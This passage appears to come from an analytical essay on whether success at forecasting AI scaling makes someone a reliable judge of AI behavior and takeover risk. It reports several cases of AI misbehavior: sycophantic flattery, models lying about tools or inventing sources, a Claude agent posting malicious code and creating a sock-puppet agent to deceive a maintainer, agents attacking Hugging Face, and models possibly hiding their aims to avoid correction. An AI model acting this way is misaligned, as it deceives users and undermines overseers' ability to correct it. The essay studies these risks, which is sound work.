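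Stock traders fail the first condition. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, its price would already have risen, so years of practice can't teach a trader to predict the rise. A cue doesn't have to be right every time, though. Good poker players lose many hands but still learn to recognize favorable bets.

A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this feeling the "illusion of validity". Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even if the evidence is weak. A researcher could therefore be convinced by their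 own neat story about why a model will turn out honest or deceptive, without the story being any more likely to be true.

Good feedback can correct overconfidence. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. But when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. These forecasters make a forecast every day and find out within 24 hours whether they were right.

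### Fractionated expertise

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who found experts unimpressive had mostly studied judgments of human behavior, as in clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Shanteau found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors performed well, and that stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

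Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others. They think this is the usual case. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

The limits of a person's skill are hard to see, even for that person. A financial analyst may be good at valuing a company and get plenty of feedback that confirms this skill. Predicting whether the company's shares will rise draws on the same knowledge and feels like the same job, but hardly anyone can do it reliably.

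Expertise in pretraining was fractionated in this way. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a reasonable curve for loss but gave bad advice about model size, which developers followed for about two years. A developer who trained an oversized model and got the expected loss would have had no reason to doubt the advice, because they could have discovered the error only by training a second, smaller model on more text.

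Shanteau's distinction between behavior and static subjects only partly applies to AI. Human behavior is hard to predict partly because it has many hidden causes, and a psychologist can't return a patient to an earlier state and try again. A developer can give the same model the same prompt a thousand times, or change one word and see how the response changes. This should make a model's behavior easier to learn to predict than a person's, if researchers get to see the outcomes they want to predict.

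### How much feedback researchers get

The table applies the two conditions to the three kinds of forecast. The first three rows concern the chance to learn, and the last two concern the cues.

| | Pretraining loss | Task scores | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in a year | Thousands of small runs, very few large ones | Dozens to hundreds of models | Thousands of single replies, but only about five major updates to a product |
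| Delay before the result | Under an hour for the smallest models | About half an hour in the fastest experiments, much longer for real work | Seconds for one reply, days for a common fault, possibly forever for a rare one |
| Clarity of the result | One number with an exact definition | Clear for a fixed setup, but a new setup can change a score by 30 points | Low: audits of cheating found rates from 0.3% to 37.1% |
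| Validity of the cues | Very high: errors of about 0.2% in the best forecasts | High for one training method (errors of about 2 points), lower across methods | Moderate for common faults, unknown for situations nobody has tested |
| How fast the cues go out of date | Slowly, unless the data, tokenizer or training method changes | Within months: top scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to over 70% in eight | With each round of post-training, every two to three months for the GPT-5 series |

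The figures for loss come from researchers who work on little else. In their tuning experiments, Lourie and colleagues trained more than 3,200 models at the four smallest sizes alone. Most AI researchers see far fewer runs, and even specialists see very few large ones. Intuition about loss should therefore be best for small models and weaker for the expensive runs that matter most.

For behavior, the number of trials depends on the question. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Suppose a tester's hunches about whether an update will cause trouble are right 70% of the time. Over five updates, the tester has about a 53% chance of being right at least four times, while someone flipping a coin has about a 19% chance. Being right four or five times would be weak evidence of skill, and the tester could learn little from it about which signs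 to trust.

Each update also combined many small changes to training. If users dislike the result, the tester doesn't learn which change caused it. But in a tuning experiment, a researcher can change the learning rate alone and see the effect on loss.

Researchers who fine-tune small models can run many more experiments on behavior. Someone who guessed each result in *Alignment Forecasting* before seeing it would get useful practice. But what they learned would apply mainly to small fine-tuning datasets, and training a new frontier model is a much larger and more varied process.

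### Frequent feedback and valid feedback

Frequent feedback can teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked if it is missing or misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of an early 20th-century doctor in New York who was famous for detecting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. His predictions always came true because he felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and spread the disease to them.

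They recommend comparing the setting where a person learned with the one where that person makes the prediction. More experience helps if the two settings differ only by chance, but it may not help if the difference is systematic, because every new case has the same flaw.

This can happen with user ratings. Suppose an update makes a chatbot more flattering and less useful, and 55% of users prefer the new version when they compare single answers. With 100 ratings, there is about an 82% chance that most will favor the worse version. With 10,000 ratings, it is almost certain, so collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had this weakness.

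Benchmark scores are a milder case. A researcher who tests a model every day may become very skilled at predicting its next score. But if the benchmark has clear instructions and automatic scoring, the researcher learns little about how the model handles vague requests when a person has to judge the result. METR found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically, so someone who learned only from automatic scores would probably expect too much of models in real jobs.

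Even tuning experiments can mislead a researcher who gives up too early. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which a manager drops a new process after a bad start and never finds out that it would have worked. Lourie and colleagues' smallest models usually looked poor after only four random configurations. A researcher who abandoned a good new design after four tries would probably remember it as a bad one, and wouldn't learn otherwise unless someone else tried it again.

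A developer's release decisions also limit what it can learn. A personnel manager sees how the people they hired turned out, but not how the people they rejected would have done. Similarly, a developer that holds back a model because testers are uneasy about it may never find out whether the testers were right. OpenAI learned that its testers had noticed a real problem with a GPT-4o update only because it released the update anyway.

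The setting can also change after people have learned from it. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does little harm when someone wants help with a spreadsheet, but it can do a lot of harm when they are deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. Testers who had learned from the earlier mix of requests could have judged the model's tone correctly and still underestimated the harm from its flattery.

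### Do researchers need intuition at all?

AI researchers forecast loss largely from data and explicit models, so research on the intuition of nurses and firefighters has little to do with these forecasts. Using data and explicit models is also a good reason to trust them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better than people in 63 studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8.

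Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to beat people in two situations. When the cues are weak, a formula can use them consistently, while people give different answers to the same case on different days. When the cues are nearly perfect, a formula avoids people's occasional lapses of attention. Loss forecasts are close to the second situation. Forecasting misalignment from a fine-tuning dataset is closer to the first, and a simple formula did beat GPT-5.6 Sol at that task.

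But to use a formula, forecasters must know which variables to include, have a reliable measure of the outcome and a set of similar past cases, and expect conditions to stay roughly the same. Good intuition has similar requirements. Forecasts of training loss meet all of them, but forecasts of a new frontier model's behavior meet few, because researchers disagree about how to count cheating, there are few comparable releases, and developers keep changing their post-training. Researchers can still make an explicit argument about such a model, but they have to rely on judgment for many of the premises.

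Explicit reasoning also produces errors, and these can be rare but huge, unlike the small, frequent errors that are usual in intuition. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) describes a shopper who expects to pay about $100 for groceries and gets a bill for $2,376.53 because the clerk misplaced a decimal point. The shopper's rough guess could never give the exact total, but it is enough to show that the calculation went wrong.

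The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues had faulty constants, but their two other methods gave a reason to doubt its result. Most claims about behavior have no second method to check them against.

People who know the right method don't always use it. In 1969, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked statistics experts, including two textbook authors, how large a sample various studies needed. The experts relied on intuition and gave wrong answers, even though they knew the relevant rules. Machine learning researchers who know how noisy a 15-question test is may likewise read too much into one good score.

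### Can theory take the place of feedback?

People can also know things they never learned by trial and error. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, so a field can accumulate knowledge that no single person had enough experience to acquire. A good theory of how training shapes behavior could give AI researchers this kind of knowledge, even if each of them sees only a few releases.

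Relying on a theory works if someone has tested it. Doctors used bloodletting for centuries, and their shared confidence in it was no evidence that it worked. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks widely used an elegant formula to estimate the risk that many investments would fail together. It left out ways one failure could cause others, such as falling house prices that dragged down a whole part of the market.

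Researchers have tested some theories about AI behavior much better than others. Gao and colleagues' law for flawed rewards correctly predicted results they had not yet seen, so researchers can reasonably apply it to similar cases without repeating the experiment. Experiments give some support to the idea that a model falls back on characters from its pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation, but nobody has turned this idea into a formula that predicts how often a new model will misbehave.

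Experiments suggest that general knowledge of a field is not enough to choose well between research ideas. On the task where Wen and colleagues' panel of researchers did no better than chance, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time before fine-tuning. Other leading models did little better, even when they could look up earlier papers. Fine-tuning on past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 77%, a large gain even though the 52% somewhat understates what the model knew. An answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas switched places.

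Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning did not help. Wen and colleagues kept only the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and the trained model scored 48%. They suspect that much of this reasoning was unsound and had reached the right answer by luck. People who learn from success stories may have the same problem, because a good result can make a bad explanation look right.

The 77% also shows that the descriptions contain valid cues, which the researchers on the panel had apparently not learned to use. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* supports this with a separate set of 11,488 pairs, on which a small model with 8 billion parameters also reached 77% after fine-tuning. Mathematical complexity seems to have misled people, who often chose the more complex idea on pairs where it did worse. Researchers read many impressive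 ideas but seldom predict the results before they see them, so they may get little practice at telling which impressive ideas will work.

### What daily experience can teach

The most convincing case for intuition about behavior comes from people who use models all day. At OpenAI, experienced designers who know well how the company wants its models to behave do hands-on testing, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt something was off before OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of other signals to check before a release, and notes that the testers sensed a problem anyway.

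This resembles the nurses' skill, because the testers noticed something real before the measurements showed it, and most could not name it. Kahneman and Klein consider recognizing that a case is unusual a sign of real expertise, so a vague feeling that a model is off could be more useful than the tester's explanation of it. Interviews like the ones with the nurses might show what the testers had noticed, and developers could then write a test for it.

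But one success is weak evidence, because nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one would mean little. Interconnects also says that strange models are common during development, that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one, and that testers can feel they are talking themselves into an opinion.

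Daily use should train judgments about common behavior that the user can check right away. Someone who reads 50 replies a day, 250 days a year, sees 12,500 a year. That is plenty to learn how a model's tone changes with the wording of a request, when it tends to refuse, or, if the user runs the code it writes, which kinds of code it gets wrong. An experienced user could probably also tell after an hour that a new version is more talkative or more eager to please than the last.

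Our user learns much less from the same experience about how often uncommon faults occur. Lying about tools was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. But in the two months or so before the next release, the user would meet only one or two cases with GPT-5.2 and four or five with GPT-5.4, and few people would notice that difference.

Successful deception is worse still, because it produces false feedback. If a model invents a source and the user doesn't check, the user counts the answer as a good one. The more convincing the model's false claims are, the more the user trusts it. Hogarth calls this kind of environment wicked, and notes that people in one can grow more confident in wrong beliefs. Users can get accurate feedback by checking claims against the original documents or the agent's logs, but only on the claims they check.

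Users also can't learn much from daily use about situations they never see. Someone who has spent a year with a polite and careful assistant has learned how it acts in ordinary work with one person watching, but has had no practice predicting what it will do among hundreds of other agents, when a task is impossible, or after further post-training. Their feel for the current model might help them notice early that the next one is different, but only after they start using it.

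## Does success with scaling laws support claims about behavior and safety?

Someone who predicted early that larger language models would keep improving deserves some credit as a forecaster, but that record should make us only slightly more confident in their claims about how future models will behave. Trends in loss and capabilities can support the claim that AI will soon be very powerful, but judging whether it will be safe requires evidence about behavior.

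### How published arguments use scaling laws

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) begins its case with scaling laws, which people who later founded the company developed in 2019. It argues that rapid progress will probably continue because more computation makes models better. In 2019, it had seemed possible that difficulties with logical reasoning, long-term memory and other abilities would stop this progress. Models then overcame some of these difficulties, which made most of the company's researchers more confident that progress would continue.

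Scaling laws support only one premise of the argument that AI could be dangerous, which is that systems far more competent than people may arrive soon. The rest of the argument is that people might be unable to check such systems, just as a chess novice can't easily tell when a grandmaster makes a bad move, and that the results could be dire if the systems' goals conflicted with ours.

Anthropic calls predicting the behavior of AI systems in the near future "very difficult", and predicting the safety of later systems "even harder". It does not claim that discovering scaling laws made anyone a good judge of safety.

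Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, gave nearly the same history in a statement for US senators. Kaplan put it at the start of a section headed "AI Safety Risks". In that passage Kaplan claims only that performance improves predictably, but readers could easily take the founders' success as support for the claims that follow.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, appeals more directly to forecasters' track records. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that those who foresaw recent progress "were scoffed at, but all they did was trust the trendlines", and calls it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2027. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists trusting the trendlines as the first of ten takeaways from the essay, and warns that it relies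 on a lot of speculation. But the advice to trust the trendlines concerns what AI will be able to do, not whether it will be safe.

Scaling has also reassured some researchers. In early 2024, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, estimated a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining alone would produce catastrophically misaligned models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he lowered his estimate to 1–5% because pretrained models had remained predictors of text, without goals of their own, "even through substantial scaling".

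The odds fall by a factor of 2.6 between the midpoints of those ranges, 7.5% and 3%. By Bayes's rule, that is the right change if a real problem would have had about a 60% chance of appearing by then. This is a reasonable use of scaling as evidence, because Hubinger relied on how larger models behaved, not on how well anyone had predicted their loss.

These cases involve three different inferences. A reader might trust the people who succeeded with scaling laws, use their method to predict behavior, or infer the consequences of the predicted growth in ability.

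### What one success says about a forecaster

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a forecaster has good general judgment, and that people with good judgment succeed at a given forecast 90% of the time. If others succeed with probability *q*, then after one success

P(good judgment | success) = (0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *q*)

If a prediction comes mostly from applying the formula, *q* might be 0.8, and success raises the 30% to only 33%. If someone bet on scaling early, when most people doubted it, *q* might be 0.3, and success raises the 30% to 56%. Someone who fits a standard scaling law today is close to the first case. The people who bet on scaling around 2019 are closer to the second, so their success is stronger evidence about them.

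Even 56% is too high if the forecaster made five independent bets, rather than one, and their admirers mention only one that worked. People without good judgment would succeed at least once in five tries 83% of the time, so the probability of good judgment would rise only to 34%.

Good judgment must then also help with questions about behavior. Suppose people who have it answer such questions correctly 70% of the time, and everyone else 50%. Before the success, we should expect this forecaster to be right 56% of the time. That rises to 61% after the early, contested success and to 56.5% after the easy one. These estimates may overstate the gains, since experts are often skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, and the 2022 forecasting tournament found no significant link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

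In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that outsiders can use track records to judge experts whose reasoning they can't follow. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. Outsiders can check forecasts of training loss in much the same way, but those forecasts only establish a track record of predicting loss. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether AI systems will try to escape human control.

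Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about experts who judge questions outside their field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize–winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Pauling's expertise in chemistry did not make him a reliable judge of medical evidence.

Pauling disagreed with doctors who knew more than he did. Scaling researchers who speak about safety can fairly reply that they aren't overruling anyone better qualified, since there is no established field of expertise on AI systems that don't exist yet. But this lack of experts is a reason to be less confident in everyone's judgment, including the researchers' own and their critics'. Some parts of the question also do have experts. The risk of an AI takeover depends partly on whether governments slow development and how well companies protect their models from theft,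 and specialists in politics and security know more about these than most machine learning researchers.

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged people to stop deferring to industry insiders. They pointed to years of overoptimism about self-driving cars and argued that extrapolating trends takes little technical expertise. They also stressed commercial motives, arguing that Ilya Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money, and to emphasize scaling's limits once he ran a startup with far less computing power.

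Narayanan and colleagues' complaint about insiders' records looks weaker now. By Todd's count, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about 2025 and 2026, while most other groups expected too little progress. Narayanan and colleagues also compared the limits of reinforcement learning to those that ended an earlier wave of hype, but reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in math and coding. They were right that progress would be uneven. Their warning about motives still holds, especially for claims about AI's effects on the world, which are harder to check than benchmark forecasts.

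### Applying the method to behavior

Extending a trend is riskier for behavior than for loss. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1%, less than a third of Opus 5's. Another drop by the same factor would have put the later Claude Fable 5.2 at about 1.2%, but it cheated as often as Opus 5.5.

Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and Fable belongs to a different line of models from Opus. But forecasters of behavior seldom have data on many more models. For example, OpenAI's study of deployment simulation covered only four releases.

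Confirmed loss forecasts also don't establish that new abilities will emerge with scale. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak version of the scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is that error falls as a power law as compute grows, and experiments could disprove it. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls. They argue that nothing could disprove the strong version because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

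Forecasts of specific benchmark scores have since made parts of the strong version testable. Claims about behavior also need to be specific enough to test. Almost no result could disprove the claim that "larger models will become deceptive." A testable version would be "a model trained this way will lie about its work in more than 1% of these tasks."

Aschenbrenner's advice to trust trends has worked well for AI capabilities since 2024, but it is risky as a general rule. Processor clock speeds and passenger aircraft speeds both rose for decades and then leveled off. People who remember only the trends that continued will overestimate how often trusting a trend works.

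The method can work for behavior when researchers measure the behavior itself and check their forecasts, as Gao and colleagues did with flawed rewards and Jones and colleagues did with rare harmful answers. We should trust their formulas because of these tests, whether or not the researchers had ever worked on scaling laws.

### From greater ability to danger

A model's abilities limit how much harm it can do, so it makes sense to inspect more capable models more closely. A model that can't find security flaws won't break into a bank's systems, whatever its tendencies. Some regulations use training compute to decide which models need extra attention. However, Narayanan and colleagues call such thresholds arbitrary, and compute is a poor guide to how a model tends to behave.

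The risk of an AI takeover can be broken into steps:

P(takeover) = P(AI is able to attempt it) × P(it tries, if able) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose two people agree that the first probability is 80% and the last is 50%, but one thinks there is a 2% chance that a capable AI would try and the other thinks there is a 40% chance. Their estimates of the total risk are 0.8% and 16%. If a perfect forecast of ability raised the 80% to 100%, their estimates would become 1% and 20%. They would still differ by a factor of 20, because they disagree about behavior.

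Scaling laws don't settle the first step either. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures' reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, traces the two sides' biggest disagreement to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects this to begin within two to ten years. But a scaling law assumes the training method stays the same, and self-improving AI would keep changing it.

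Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, also expects such a loop. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the six months after AI fully automates AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. Progress would have to be almost 20 times as fast as it has been. He calls the existing evidence very uncertain, and no scaling law for loss could confirm the claim.

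Narayanan and colleagues also doubt the later steps. They call the connection between gains in ability and AI's social or economic impact "extremely weak", because companies take years to build products and customers take years to adopt them. This is a good reason to expect slow economic change, but it applies less to misbehaving agents, which can do damage before customers adopt them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

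### Inside knowledge

Insiders may deserve extra trust for reasons unrelated to scaling laws, because they can use models before release and see how those models behave inside the company. Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2024 that this puts insiders at most a few months ahead. That lead matters little for a three-year forecast but more for a one-year forecast. If time horizons double every four months, a model seen three months before release can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best public model can.

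They also argued that whistleblowers who hinted at secret knowledge had mostly relied on the same speculation as everyone else. Companies now have more information that outsiders lack. OpenAI paused internal access to a model that had failed in new ways, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its review. Someone who has read such records could have good reasons for a warning, even if outsiders can't see those reasons. But working at a leading company doesn't mean that a person has read them, so outsiders should ask what a warning is based on and press for the evidence where possible.

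Early access is also less useful for predicting models that are very different from current ones. In 2025, Hubinger described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but worried about later ones. Daily work with current models can't settle whether he is right to worry.

### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

Some warnings depend on how hard behavior is to predict. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes a range of possibilities: existing safety methods might be nearly enough, safety might require a great deal of work, or it might be impossible. Anthropic did not choose among them, but it warned that the worst case might look like the best one until AI became very powerful.

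With invented numbers, someone this uncertain could reason as follows:

| Possibility | Probability | Chance of catastrophe if true | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Safety is hard but achievable | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Safety is unachievable | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.3% |

Nearly two-thirds of the risk comes from a possibility that this person thinks is 90% likely to be false. They could estimate a risk of about 10% and still expect things to go well. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly explains that inside an AI lab such a figure can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology".

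A warning of this kind doesn't require a good record of predicting behavior, and other people's failed predictions make it stronger. But nobody can derive a particular number from uncertainty alone. If the person in the table moved eight percentage points of probability from "unachievable" to "easy", the total risk would fall to about 4.5%, and no experiment so far could determine which estimate is right. The same uncertainty is also a reason not to be confident that future models will be safe.

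### The estimates of Hubinger and Christiano

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself.

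Christiano, who joined the OpenAI board the same week, has given several estimates. His November estimates come from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen, and from a lecture that Wells describes in *Driverless* (2026).

| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | Human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
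| Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September | The same | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | 1 year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | 3 years | "something like a coin flip" |

The coin flip in the table assumes that nobody slows down and the 15% does not, so the two figures don't show that Christiano's three-year estimate more than tripled in two months. The change in the one-year estimate is also unclear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treats the November figure as 10%. But the September estimate of 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1% if we compare ratios, since 4% is 4 times 1% and 10% is only 2.5 times 4%.

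Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view because of a finding by METR and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. The mathematical results are evidence about ability, and they make it more plausible that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, could arrive soon. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about 1 in 3 if development doesn't slow. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, a total risk of 10% implies at least a 30% chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists, and mathematical proofs can't support that 30% figure.

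Christiano argues that reinforcement learning could lead agents to deceive or overpower the people who control them, because it trains them to get as much reward as they can. He also relies on examples of misbehavior. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts one of them, in which a Claude agent that AISI was testing posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent then created a second agent that posed as a user, to persuade the person who maintained the code that the change was reasonable. This is direct evidence that an agent can deceive people to finish a task, but it doesn't show how often agents do so, or whether a much more capable one would try to take over.

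Hubinger's worry is also about training, specifically on long tasks. An AI trained to run a business for years would get more reward if it gathered money and influence, and it might learn to hide its aims so that nobody changed them. In 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that training on such tasks would cause a catastrophic problem, and in late 2025 he wrote that developers had barely begun this training. Its results could lower his estimate, as results from pretraining did for pretraining. But a model that hid its aims well would behave as well in tests as a safe one, so good test results should reassure him less this time.

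Neither man bases his estimate on having predicted loss, and neither is best known for work on scaling laws. Anthropic's founders discovered scaling laws, but that discovery has little to do with behavior, so it is not a reason to believe Hubinger or to dismiss him.

Support from other experts adds some evidence, though less than it seems. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Goldman argued that agreement among experts counts for more when they reached their views independently, but these researchers read much of the same work. Christiano's change of mind is somewhat more informative because, according to Semafor, he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make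 it safe.

Commercial motives don't explain the warnings well either. Axios notes that some people saw Hubinger's post as marketing before Anthropic's stock market launch, while others saw it as a blunder. Christiano wants AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, a pause he thinks would last months. OpenAI would have little commercial reason to want such a pause.

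Christiano gave the most defensible reading of these numbers in September, when he said that they express roughly how big he thinks the problem is and don't come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. The next year is unlikely to settle who is right. If no takeover happens by November 2027, that will favor an estimate of 1% over an estimate of 10% by a factor of only 1.1, since the probability of no takeover was 99% under the first and 90% under the second.
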